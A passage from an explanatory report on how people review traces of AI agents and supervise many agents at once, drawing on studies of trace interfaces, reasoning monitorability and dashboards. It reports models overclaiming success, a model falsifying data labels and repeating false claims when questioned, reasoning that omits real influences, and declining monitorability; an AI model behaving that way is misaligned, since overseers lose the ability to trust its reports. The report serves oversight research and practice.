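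Whatever its format, the display should spare the operator from working out whether an old report is still true, which RoboLeader left to its users. "Fog reported one hour ago" doesn't show whether the road is still foggy. If the depot's records show that three in ten reports of a blocked aisle are out of date after an hour, robot 7's display could show that figure beside the report, or show a fresh camera picture instead. The manager can then compare how often the supervisor checks new and old reports. If she checks both equally often, the display of uncertainty isn't affecting her decisions.

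## Reviewing the traces of language-model agents

RoboLeader's explanations were a single line long. A language-model agent that works for ten minutes can leave pages of text and dozens of screenshots. The person responsible for it often looks at them only after the agent has finished, and then has to decide whether to accept the result.

### What the reviewer sees

Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, has an agent that browses the web, runs code and works with files. Its trace is fairly typical. It starts with the task and the agent's plan, followed by the individual actions, with text explaining each one and a short summary of each group of actions. Screenshots taken at intervals show what was in the browser. The trace ends with the final answer and a summary of how the agent reached it.

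The trace below, including its prices, is invented, but it follows a task used in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). A Seattle family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, plans to visit the aquarium four times in a year. They ask how much they would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets.

| Part of the trace | Content |
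|---|---|
| Plan | Find the daily ticket prices, find the price of an annual pass, calculate the difference |
| Action 1 | Open the aquarium's ticket page. Adults pay $40 and children under 3 get in free |
| Screenshot | The ticket page, with an empty tick box beside "Washington resident" |
| Written reasoning | "I can't find a price for a five-year-old. I'll estimate $30." |
| Action 2 | Open the membership page. A family pass costs $300 |
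| Action 3 | Calculate 4 × (2 × 40 + 30) − 300 = 140 |
| Summary | "I compared the aquarium's daily and annual prices. You will save $140." |

The agent made a sensible plan, used the official website, and did the arithmetic correctly, but its answer rests on two assumptions. It guessed the older child's ticket price, and a reviewer can find this guess in the written reasoning but not in the summary. It also assumed that the family lives outside Washington, and the only sign of this in the trace is an empty box in a screenshot. If residents pay $32 for an adult and $20 for a five-year-old, four visits cost $336, and the family saves $36 instead of $140.

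### Three studies from Microsoft Research

In February 2026, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published three studies of people reviewing agent traces, each with 12 participants. All worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents, so they were probably better prepared than most users.

In the opening study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had participants use Magentic-UI to run three tasks at once, and participants could correct the agent as it worked. The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors. They don't state which language model the agent used. Of the completed attempts, they counted wrong results in 1 of 9 for putting a pizza in an online basket, 5 of 10 for collecting tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 for the aquarium task.

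In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. This was the most common fault in the task, and it is the one in the invented trace. Three participants noticed it, but none of them worked out the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed they were not Washington residents, one because the agent prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

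For the next study, the researchers designed three shorter ways to present a finished run. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions, and the second was a paragraph with links to screenshots. The third was a list of requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions it had made. Participants judged whether the agent's answers were correct, and they could always see the full trace beside the shorter version. Eight of them had also taken part in the opening study. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

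| Presentation | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Participants did best with the list, but each presentation came with its own three tasks, so the list's tasks may have been easier. Participants could answer that they had too little information, and the researchers counted this as correct for some tasks but not others. People using the list spent longer and went back to the full trace more often, which may explain part of its advantage.

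The last study compared Magentic-UI's usual trace with a new interface that added a list of requirements and assumptions. Each item linked to the text and screenshots that supported it, and each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each interface. The answers came from runs that used GPT-5, and half of them were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could use a web browser to check it.

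| | Usual trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 4 min 31 s | 3 min 50 s |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The averages in the paper imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The two extra correct judgements with the new interface came from participants rejecting fewer right answers. So the new interface made participants faster and more confident but didn't help them catch more errors.

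With so few participants, even the effects on speed and confidence are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for confidence in wrong answers barely excludes it. Many participants also used the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

These reviews took almost four minutes on average. At that speed, the depot's supervisor would need about 45 minutes to review the 12 requests allowed each hour, but she has only 90 seconds for each. Releasing a van is probably easier to judge than a question that needs several web pages, but she still can't rely on reading whole traces, whereas the investigator can because he or she has a day.

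### Why a sensible process misleads

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they most often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps followed from the plan and seemed logical, "so I would believe it is correct".

A sensible-looking process is weak evidence that the answer is right, because most runs with wrong answers also look sensible. Suppose the process looks sensible in 95 per cent of runs with a right answer and 85 per cent of runs with a wrong one. A reviewer who initially thought both outcomes equally likely should be only 53 per cent sure that the answer is right after seeing a sensible process, since 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 0.53. In the aquarium trace, the agent used the wrong prices, but its plan and formula would have been the same with the correct ones.

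A strange process is much better evidence of an error. One participant caught a wrong list of family hikes by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the people recommending the hikes had children. Removing the process from the display would therefore be a mistake. Several participants also felt lost when the list separated facts from the steps that produced them.

Supporting evidence can mislead reviewers in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. In the Microsoft studies, some participants accepted wrong answers because they saw evidence for every criterion they had thought of, and others hadn't opened all the screenshots. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

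Passing tests have a similar effect on people who review code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality, but participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

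Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked averaged 4.1 for the defects they caught and 3.5 for those they missed, and were more informative than their confidence.

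### What summaries leave out

A summary of a trace can repeat the agent's mistakes because it relies on the agent's account of what happened. In the one failed pizza order, the log listed three items added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket in the browser held only two. Even an accurate summary of that log would have been wrong about the basket. The new interface in the third study had the same weakness. The researchers wrote its annotations by hand and gave a requirement a green tick if the trace recorded it as met, even when the trace was wrong.

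An accurate summary can also leave out the detail that matters. The guess about the child's ticket is one short remark in the middle of the aquarium trace, and anyone shortening the trace would be tempted to cut it. The guess is important because it affects the answer, but that effect is hard to see without redoing the calculation.

Looking only at the finished product has similar limits. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that do scientific work, describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its visible output. The agent never fully completed a task. Many faults can produce the same visible output, so the feedback couldn't identify which one to fix. A blank chart, for instance, may come from a missing file or a misspelled column name.

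### Seeing what the agent did not do

In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent didn't scroll down to the appetiser section, although the section's heading was visible. A list of actions doesn't show this omission. A participant in the third study said he could check whether individual facts were right but not whether the agent's search was complete.

A display can show some of these omissions. Participants in the second study liked that the list of requirements showed what the agent had been unable to find. One complained that the other two presentations conveyed unwarranted confidence. The researchers therefore gave unknown and contradicted requirements different symbols in their next interface. It would also help to mark anything the agent never looked for, since "no evidence found" means little if it didn't search.

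Assumptions are also omissions, because the agent took one path without asking about the others. Magentic-UI's agent consistently treated families as Washington residents when they asked about the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page. It consistently treated them as non-residents when they asked about the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box. In both cases it made the assumption that required less work. Reviewers can therefore look first at boxes, filters and menus that the agent left at their default settings.

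Some assumptions are easier to correct while the agent is still working. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten often watched the agent for mistakes, though participants mostly found the traces illegible. The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel beside the main conversation. In it, a separate assistant reads the run and points out decisions that the user never specified. In a test with 16 people, Sidecar helped them notice gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished work. It also increased their mental workload, partly because some suggestions concerned steps too far ahead.

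### Written reasoning as evidence

Only the sentence about the five-year-old's ticket showed directly that the agent had guessed, so a reviewer who skipped the written reasoning would probably have missed the guess. But she may not have access to all of the model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, outside developers could see only summaries of the reasoning from OpenAI's reasoning models as of May 2026. Anthropic offered full text or summaries, but some of its newest models omitted the reasoning by default. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary may leave out signs of doubt and changes of mind, or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was, though they did not test how often this happens.

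Even the full text may not give the real reasons for an action. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer or action. A common test is to change something that might influence the model and see whether it mentions the change. For example, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a note that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C because of the note but explains its choice only in terms of the subject matter, its reasoning has left out a real cause. The test covers only the influence the researcher added, so a model that mentions the professor may still leave out something else. A model's answers can also vary between runs, so a single switch could be chance.

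Reasoning is monitorable if a reader can detect what they are looking for in it, such as an error or a broken rule. Li and colleagues argue that evidence of either faithfulness or monitorability doesn't establish the other. They report two studies of models whose internal activity they could examine.

Li and colleagues studied models that analysed computer code for security flaws. Altering the activity associated with identifying a flaw changed the main model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random alterations. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the answer. The researchers then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the analyses. The jury was given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a correct reference answer, but marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

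The jury unanimously accepted an analysis that wrongly claimed a program reserved too little memory for a piece of text. According to the analysis, a special character would make the program underestimate the text's length. The function that measures the text does stop at that character, but so do the functions that copy it, so there was enough room. A reader needed to know enough about programming to spot the error, whether or not the model had reported its reasoning faithfully. Two human experts given the same material agreed with each other moderately well, and much better than the jury agreed with either of them.

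In the other study, a monitor correctly identified when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answers. But a simple rule that looked only at the final answers did equally well, so the result doesn't show that reading the reasoning helped.

### A model that writes down less

OpenAI tests monitorability with a set of tasks that Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about the first model's behavior, such as whether a hint influenced it. The monitor may have access to only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or both. Its score depends on how many real cases it detects and how many of the others it correctly clears, so flagging everything doesn't earn a high score. In these tests, longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, and monitors that can read the reasoning do substantially better than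 those that see only actions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model on 3 September 2026, reports a substantial decline in how well monitors can judge the model from its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. The main cause is that Astra writes less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. In several tests, the gap largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of the same length.

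It remained in two tests, including a set of health questions in which a patient's opinion influenced the answers. Astra's reasoning often justified the answer as if Astra had reached it independently. But its final answers to the health questions acknowledged the influence more often than its predecessor's did, so a reviewer should read both the reasoning and the final answer. Monitors given only Astra's actions and outputs generally scored higher than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol, while those given everything generally scored lower.

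These results come from a model reading another model's reasoning, and a person might do better or worse. OpenAI said it released Astra despite the decline because it had found the model more likely than its predecessor to respect security and safety restrictions. But it warned that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

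Models may write less reasoning because they can do more without it. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) used more than 30,000 questions to measure what models can do without written reasoning. They express the result as the time a person would need for tasks that a model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5 reached just over 3 minutes, and the figure for leading models has doubled roughly every year for six years. Their median forecast is that it could exceed 25 minutes by 2030. That may underestimate the growth, because OpenAI mentions tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that Astra's figure may be about ten times higher than before. An agent could therefore make decisions that would take a person several minutes without leaving any written reasoning for a reviewer to read.

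### Why it is still worth reading

The best argument for reading an agent's reasoning comes from OpenAI's tests, in which monitors that see the reasoning still do better on average than those that see only actions. The reasoning may also help to show whether an agent that did a task badly made an honest mistake or underperformed on purpose, since its actions may look the same in both cases. Harder tasks still require models to write their reasoning down, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can do that reasoning while disguising it as something else. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", and that the company credits it with helping to reduce misbehaviour in its models.

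A reviewer should give more weight to a problem the agent mentions in its reasoning than to the absence of any mention. Suppose 10 of every 100 runs contain an unsupported guess. The agent mentions the guess in its reasoning in 6 of those 10 runs, and appears to mention one in 1 of the 90 runs that contain none. If the reviewer reads about a guess, there is about an 86 per cent chance (6 in 7) that the run contains one. If she doesn't, the chance falls from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent (4 in 93).

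Suppose a new model writes less and mentions only 2 of the 10 guesses. If its reasoning doesn't mention a guess, the chance of one falls only to about 8 per cent (8 in 97), so she learns almost nothing. A mention is still worth following up, because two in three are correct. The numbers are invented, but they show why operators who change models should check again how much they can learn from the reasoning.

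### Agents' reports about themselves

A reviewer who asks an agent whether it did the job properly may get an overstated answer. OpenAI lists overstating confidence and overclaiming success as examples of the low-severity misbehaviour that it sees most often. When OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks in simulation, its monitor flagged low-severity problems of all kinds in 13.6 per cent of Astra's runs and 19.5 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

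An agent's answers about its own work don't independently confirm what it wrote earlier, because it may repeat a false claim when questioned. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. When the researchers asked about the work afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction.

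Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, also advise against relying on self-reports for oversight. They had 800 agents play a game in pairs and divide the credit or blame after each round. Among people playing the same game, those who gave more weight to their partner's interests divided credit and blame with less bias in their own favour. Among the agents, that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. The study used only one model, Llama-3.3-70B, and the agents judged responsibility, so it is weak evidence about whether agents report facts accurately.

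Self-reports are most useful when they contain claims that someone can check against other sources. For example, a reviewer can check "I opened the membership page and found a family pass for $300" against the browser's history and the page itself, while "I compared all the prices" is hard to verify.

### A procedure for reviewing one run

Each step of the following procedure is based on a finding, but nobody has tested the procedure as a whole. Someone with thousands of traces will need software to choose which runs to review this way. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), nearly all the research it draws on about human oversight predates agents that work for long periods.

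1. Before looking at the agent's answer, write down what a correct result must satisfy and, if possible, a rough estimate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the model had got right, but brought no significant gain on those it had got wrong. People who answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the model's answers did not show this sign of overreliance. However, they scored 25 points lower than the assisted group on questions the model had got right, so the reviewer should still use the agent's answer afterwards.

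2. Compare the result with each requirement, and mark the requirement as met, contradicted or not found. The list of requirements and assumptions had the best results in the second Microsoft study. The reviewer should make her own marks before looking at any ticks on the display, because those may repeat the agent's mistakes.

3. List the choices that nobody specified, such as default settings, estimated values and the selection of sources. Only two participants in the aquarium task noticed the assumption about where they lived. If a choice would change the decision, ask the person who set the task.

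4. Check the most important facts at their source. For an order, this means opening the basket, since the pizza log listed an item that wasn't there. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes research in which people checked more when checking took less effort or when the cost of a mistake was more obvious, so the display should link directly to each source and show what is at stake.

5. Look for what the agent skipped, including pages it didn't open and sections it didn't reach. The failed recipe searches contained no false step that would have revealed the missing section.

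6. Run at least one test that the agent and its developers didn't supply. For code, this could be an unusual input, such as an empty list or a refund larger than the original payment. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most of the defects that passed the supplied checks.

7. Read the written reasoning for guesses, doubts and misread instructions, and follow up anything it reveals. Leaving it until this point reduces the risk that a sensible account will persuade the reviewer before she has checked the facts. If the reasoning is short or missing, as it often is with Astra, she should rely more on the earlier steps.

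8. Accept the result, reject it, or record that there isn't enough information to decide. The decision should depend on the completed checks rather than on how confident she feels, because the new Microsoft interface raised people's confidence in wrong answers without helping them catch more.

Reviewers may dislike the procedure even if it works. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) cites an experiment in which making people think before accepting AI advice reduced overreliance. The participants preferred less demanding systems, even though they performed worse with them. Seeing one bad mistake also may not keep reviewers careful. In the programming study, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect.

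## Showing many agents at once

A careful review of one run takes several minutes, and the depot's supervisor is responsible for 25 agents. She can look closely at only a few, so her display has to help her choose which ones. Designers can give every agent its own panel, show the group as a whole, or combine the two so that she starts with the group view and opens individual agents from there.

| Display | At the depot | Easy to notice | Easy to miss |
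|---|---|---|---|
| One panel per agent | 25 boxes, each with an agent's task and status | A robot with a flat battery | Two robots entering the same aisle from opposite ends |
| Group view | Parcels per hour and the backlog at each bay | A backlog growing at bay B | A faulty robot that barely changes the totals |
| Layered view | The group view, where each bay opens to its robots and each robot to its full record | A backlog and the robot behind it | Anything beneath an item that looks normal |

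Each panel an operator watches takes attention away from the others. In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), 12 students did the same number of tasks with either one agent at a time or two side by side. One agent recommended uncrewed vehicles for a search, and the other kept a ship on its planned path. With two agents at once, the students' average rating of their own situation awareness fell from 25.0 to 16.6, and their workload score rose from 39.8 to 48.3. They rated their awareness lowest when the two agents were of different kinds. These are self-ratings, so they don't show what the students knew. But if the depot ever hires a second supervisor, the ratings are a reason to give one person the robots and the other the dispatch agents.

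### Every drone or one symbol per group

Hundreds of agents are too many to give each its own panel, but a map can still show each agent's position. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared such a map with a more abstract display. Operators supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones. Each group searched part of a city for the best site and moved there once enough of its drones favoured it. Operators could influence the choice, for instance by sending ten more drones to investigate a site.

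One display showed all 800 drones, coloured by whether they were still searching, favoured a site or had committed to one. The other showed each group as a single symbol with four sections, and each section grew brighter as more drones entered the state it represented. Both had pop-up windows with exact numbers.

| | Every drone shown | One symbol per group |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 65% | 90% |
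| Decisions in which the group moved to the best site | 75% | 88% |
| Average time per decision | 4.3 minutes | 4.0 minutes |

Without an operator, the simulated groups chose the best site about 74 per cent of the time. Operators who saw every drone raised that rate by only about one percentage point, compared with about 14 points for those who saw the symbols.

The two displays were tested on separate groups of 28 people at different universities, so some of the gap may come from the participants or the equipment. The questions also favoured the group display because they were about groups and sites, such as which groups were investigating site 3 or whether support for site 1 would fall. The results are good evidence that a group display helps people direct groups, but they don't show whether anyone could tell what a particular drone was doing.

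The difference matters because a few drones sometimes got lost when their group moved. They missed later orders and could keep exploring a site the operator had told the group to abandon. Roundtree and colleagues think this may have led operators to repeat the order, and they suggest removing lost drones from the display after a while. They also suggest showing zero support for a site as soon as the operator orders a group to abandon it. Both changes would make it easier to choose a site. But an operator responsible for every drone would no longer see the ones that had stopped receiving her orders, and the zero would show what she ordered instead of what the drones are doing.

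Abstract displays don't always work better, even for groups. In earlier research that the paper reviews, they did worse than displays of every robot when people had to send a swarm to some places and keep it away from others. In another comparison, people predicted a swarm's movements best when they saw either every robot or an ellipse around the whole group. Displays of a few selected leaders were less useful.

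The best display may also depend on how much the agents decide for themselves. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) tested both displays with drones that could agree on a site and with drones that needed the operator to build the agreement. With the group display, operators of the more independent drones were right 88 per cent of the time and took 4.0 minutes per decision, compared with 93 per cent and 5.3 minutes for operators who had to build the agreement. Everyone used the more independent drones first, so practice may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

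### Several explanations at once

An overview can also show why agents are acting, but explanations from several agents may arrive together. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang studied this in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), using a display of four drones on a search mission. A short label beside a drone gave an event and the drone's response, such as flying lower and slower because of mist. A larger box could add camera frames and changes in speed and height.

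When the researchers tried an early version on 26 students, 83 per cent could not understand or check all the events happening at once. The researchers therefore changed the display to show the larger box only when a drone's confidence in its decision was below a set level.

They then showed 78 crowd workers one of five videos each. In two of the videos, one drone correctly reported a person and another wrongly reported mist. Among people who saw only the short labels, 64 per cent understood both drones' actions, compared with 48 per cent of those who also saw the boxes. With so few people per video, the gap could be due to chance. The result also conflicts with a second experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which showing two agents' reasoning raised 22 students' accuracy from about 75 to 82 per cent. The reasoning in that experiment may have spared the students some calculation, whereas the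 drones' boxes gave people more to read while the mission continued.

People also checked less when more was happening. When one drone reported an event, over 80 per cent of the crowd workers looked at the video feed or wanted to. When two did, only about 20 per cent looked at both feeds. Of the seven people with drone experience who watched all five videos, five accepted a false report of a person.

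The confidence rule has a serious flaw. In the video with short labels, the drone falsely reported mist with high confidence, so the display left out the evidence against the report. Only two of the seven experienced viewers noticed the mistake.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend giving priority to explanations according to both the uncertainty of an action and its consequences. A simple version multiplies the two:

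priority = chance that the agent is wrong × harm if it is wrong

Suppose a depot robot is 90 per cent sure that the path past a worker is clear, and a mistake would do 10 units of harm. Multiplying the chance of a mistake by the harm gives a priority of 0.1 × 10 = 1. Another robot is 60 per cent sure that it has read a parcel label correctly, and a mistake would do 1 unit of harm, so its priority is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If confidence alone decided what to explain, the operator would get an explanation of the label reading but not of the path past the worker. The confidence figures should come from how often similar reports have proved right.

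### Agents that flag their own states

Designers can build alerts into the agents themselves. Archibald, Calder and colleagues did this in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) for agents programmed with beliefs (the facts an agent stores about its situation), desires (what it is meant to bring about) and intentions (the plans it is carrying out).

The programming language they started from deleted a finished task whether it had succeeded or failed. They gave each task a status of pending, active, success or failure. They also added a progress estimate, which is the agent's position in its list of steps divided by the length of the list. An agent on the third of four steps shows 75 per cent. If that step fails and the agent switches to the second step of a five-step plan, the figure drops to 40 per cent. Steps can take very different amounts of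 time, so 75 per cent doesn't mean a quarter of the time remains.

The designer directs a person's attention by writing rules that give an agent a new task when it holds a certain belief. In the paper's example, a delivery drone with a failing engine lands and parks. Once its beliefs include "parked", a rule gives it the task of sending its location to a person.

Archibald and colleagues checked the design with software that explored all 44 states the modelled drone can reach. They confirmed that whenever the drone's beliefs include "parked", it eventually adopts the task of sending its location. This is stronger evidence than a few successful trials, but it doesn't show that the drone's belief is true, that the message arrives in time or that anyone reads it. The researchers didn't test the agents with users.

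An agent can flag only the states its designer thought of, so some of the rules for flagging should not require the agent to identify the problem. A depot robot might not be able to recognise that it is in a worker's way, but it can count how often it has stopped in the same place.

### Orchestrators, dashboards and graphs

Groups of language-model agents often include an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others and gathers their results. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) describes a layered display built around one. If a user asks for a trip to San Francisco, the orchestrator divides the request into goals, such as a flight, a hotel and an itinerary. The user can correct these before work begins. The orchestrator then assigns the goals to other agents, and the display shows progress towards each goal but hides the individual tasks.

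A separate program, the verifier, checks the results against conditions set at the start. If the flight lands too late for an evening show, the display marks both goals and opens a panel showing the agents and tasks involved. The orchestrator summarises the conflict, suggests repairs with their likely cost and risk, and pauses only the affected work.

The verifier reports whether each goal has been achieved, together with a score:

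score = share of hard conditions met + λ × share of soft conditions met

Hard conditions are requirements, soft ones are preferences, and λ sets how much the preferences count. Ranking plans by score alone can put a plan that fails a requirement above one that meets them all. If λ is 0.5, a plan that meets three of four requirements and every preference scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, while a plan that meets every requirement but no preferences scores 1. An overview should therefore always show whether each plan meets every requirement. Zhou built the system but left user studies for later.

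*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) shows a fleet of long-running agents as workers in a cartoon office, each at its own desk. Users can open a desk to see a feed of the agent's activity, a timeline, its commands and a detailed technical log. If an agent delegates work to other agents, they appear as small figures beside it, and users can open their traces too.

Eight people used AgentGUI and an existing dashboard to answer questions about what agents had done. They averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the other dashboard (p = 0.023). They answered 93 per cent of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80 per cent with the other dashboard, though one very low score with the other dashboard accounts for part of that gap. Each question was about a finished run by one main agent, so the study supports AgentGUI's detailed views but didn't test whether the office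 helps anyone notice which of many working agents needs attention.

AgentGUI also has an automated manager, a language model that turns an agent's task into criteria, looks for evidence in its trace and files, and either marks the work as solved or sends the agent back. In one test, agents had to produce 15 files from a synthetic patient record. A single audit raised completion from 44 to 78 per cent for one small model and from 92 to 98 per cent for a larger one. But the manager audited only work that had already failed a check that the files existed, so the test doesn't show how often the manager would mark bad work as solved. In normal use, the manager starts audits by itself only when an agent is idle, so it can miss an agent that is still working but doing the wrong thing.

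An interaction graph draws each agent as a point and each message or handoff between agents as a line. Suppose dispatch agent 1 is waiting for agent 2 to confirm a van, agent 2 is waiting for agent 3 to release the van, and agent 3 is waiting for agent 1 to confirm the load. Each agent's panel shows "waiting for confirmation", which is normal, but the graph shows a ring that will never resolve itself. The graph can also reveal an agent that all the others are waiting for, or a result that no agent picked up.

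Graphs quickly become unreadable, since 25 agents form 300 pairs. The supervisor could limit hers to handoffs that have waited more than five minutes. A graph of messages also misses other ways that agents affect each other. In the AI Village incident, agents came across the invented contact list as an empty file, so only a graph that included files would have shown that they all relied on the same one. Two robots that block each other in an aisle may not exchange any messages.

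### When the overview hides the problem

In any of these displays, an orchestrator, an auditing model or an alert rule determines what the operator sees first. Errors add up when one summary relies on another. If a dispatch agent reports 8 in 10 of the problems in its work, and an orchestrator passes on 8 in 10 of those, the supervisor hears about only 64 per cent of the problems. An auditing model may not find the rest, because even leading models find only a small fraction of the errors in raw traces.

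Several signs suggest that an overview is failing:

- Workers or customers report problems that never appeared on it.
- Its figures disagree with an independent count, such as the number of parcels scanned at the bays.
- Alerts become rarer after someone changes a model or a rule, but mistakes do not.
- The supervisor opens only the agents that the overview has flagged, so she has no way of learning what it misses.

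The last of these can be addressed by opening randomly chosen agents in full. Software that the agents can't influence should choose them, and the supervisor should look at each record before reading its summary. If she opens one agent an hour for 3 minutes, without repeats, she will get through all 25 in just over three shifts. This raises the workload estimated earlier from 38 minutes an hour to 41, just under the 70 per cent mark. She can also use these checks to estimate how often the overview misses problems. If 60 random openings of unflagged agents reveal none, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 20 such records contain a problem she would recognise.

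### A normal morning at the depot

Suppose the supervisor's overview shows the following at 10 o'clock. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Now | Usual |
|---|---|---|
| Robots working | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Trips in the past hour | 75 | 75 |
| Average time per trip | 16 min 2 s | 16 min |
| Open alerts | 0 | 0 to 2 |

Robot 14 has been blocking the only exit from aisle 4 for 40 seconds on every trip, while a worker waits to get out. This adds 2 seconds to the average trip across 20 robots, but the worker loses nearly 20 minutes a shift. No alert appears because the alert rule applies only to robots that stand still for more than 60 seconds. The software also classes the stops as "giving way to a person", which is normally good.

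A separate panel for robot 14 probably wouldn't have helped either. The robot blocks the aisle for 40 seconds of each trip of 16 minutes and 40 seconds, so an operator who glances at its current status has a 4 per cent chance of seeing it there.

The hourly random check picks robot 14. The supervisor opens its route for the past hour and sees four stops at the same point. She opens the latest one, and the camera picture shows a worker with a trolley, facing the robot. The log shows that the robot stops when someone comes within 2 metres, waits for them to move away, and backs up after 40 seconds if they haven't. The worker can't move away because the robot is blocking the exit, so both wait.

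She sets the robot to give way 3 metres before the aisle instead. She also adds an alert for any robot that stops three times in the same place within an hour, after testing the rule on last week's records to check that it wouldn't produce dozens of alerts a day. She has a button installed in each aisle for workers to report a robot in their way, because the worker in aisle 4 knew about the problem from the first trip and the overview couldn't show it.

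## Recording and reconstructing what each agent did

The supervisor could explain robot 14's stops because its log recorded when it stopped, what it had detected and how long it waited. The investigator at head office has a harder job because, by the time he hears of a loss, the van has left, the agents are doing other work, and someone may have changed their instructions. He can explain only what the depot had arranged to record.

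### What to record about one action

Suppose van 3 leaves at 14:09 without four of its 40 parcels because the dispatch agents expect the carrier to close at 15:00. But the carrier is open until 17:00, so the four parcels could have gone too. To explain the early departure, an investigator has to know which agent released the van, who authorized it, what the agent had read, what it did, what resulted and what it passed on.

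The name "dispatch agent 3" isn't enough to identify the agent, because the depot may run two copies under that name or may have changed its model since Tuesday. The record should identify which copy acted and the versions of its model, instructions and tools. It should name the rule or person that authorized the action. The supervisor approved this release, so the investigator also needs the request exactly as it appeared on the supervisor's screen.

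What the agent read is the easiest part of the record to lose. If someone corrects the schedule on Wednesday, an earlier log entry saying the agent "read the schedule" now points to a page with different contents. The depot can store each version once and log its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text that no longer matches if anyone alters a word.

An agent's action and its result need separate entries, preferably from separate systems. For example, one entry records that the agent told a gate to open, and another, from the gate's sensor, records that a van went through. An agent's own account of the result can be wrong, as when a log listed an item that was missing from a pizza order.

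What the agent passed on includes notes and files as well as messages, since another agent may act on any of them.

### A sample handoff record

The record below covers the moment when dispatch agent 2 asked dispatch agent 3 to release the van. The fields and entries are invented.

| Field | Entry | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Record and time | H-2291, 14:05:10 | Message system |
| From | Dispatch agent 2, copy 2-0419, instructions version 31 | Login system |
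| To | Dispatch agent 3, copy 3-0422, instructions version 31 | Login system |
| Request | "Release van 3 by 14:10, even if it isn't full. The carrier closes at 15:00." | Dispatch agent 2 |
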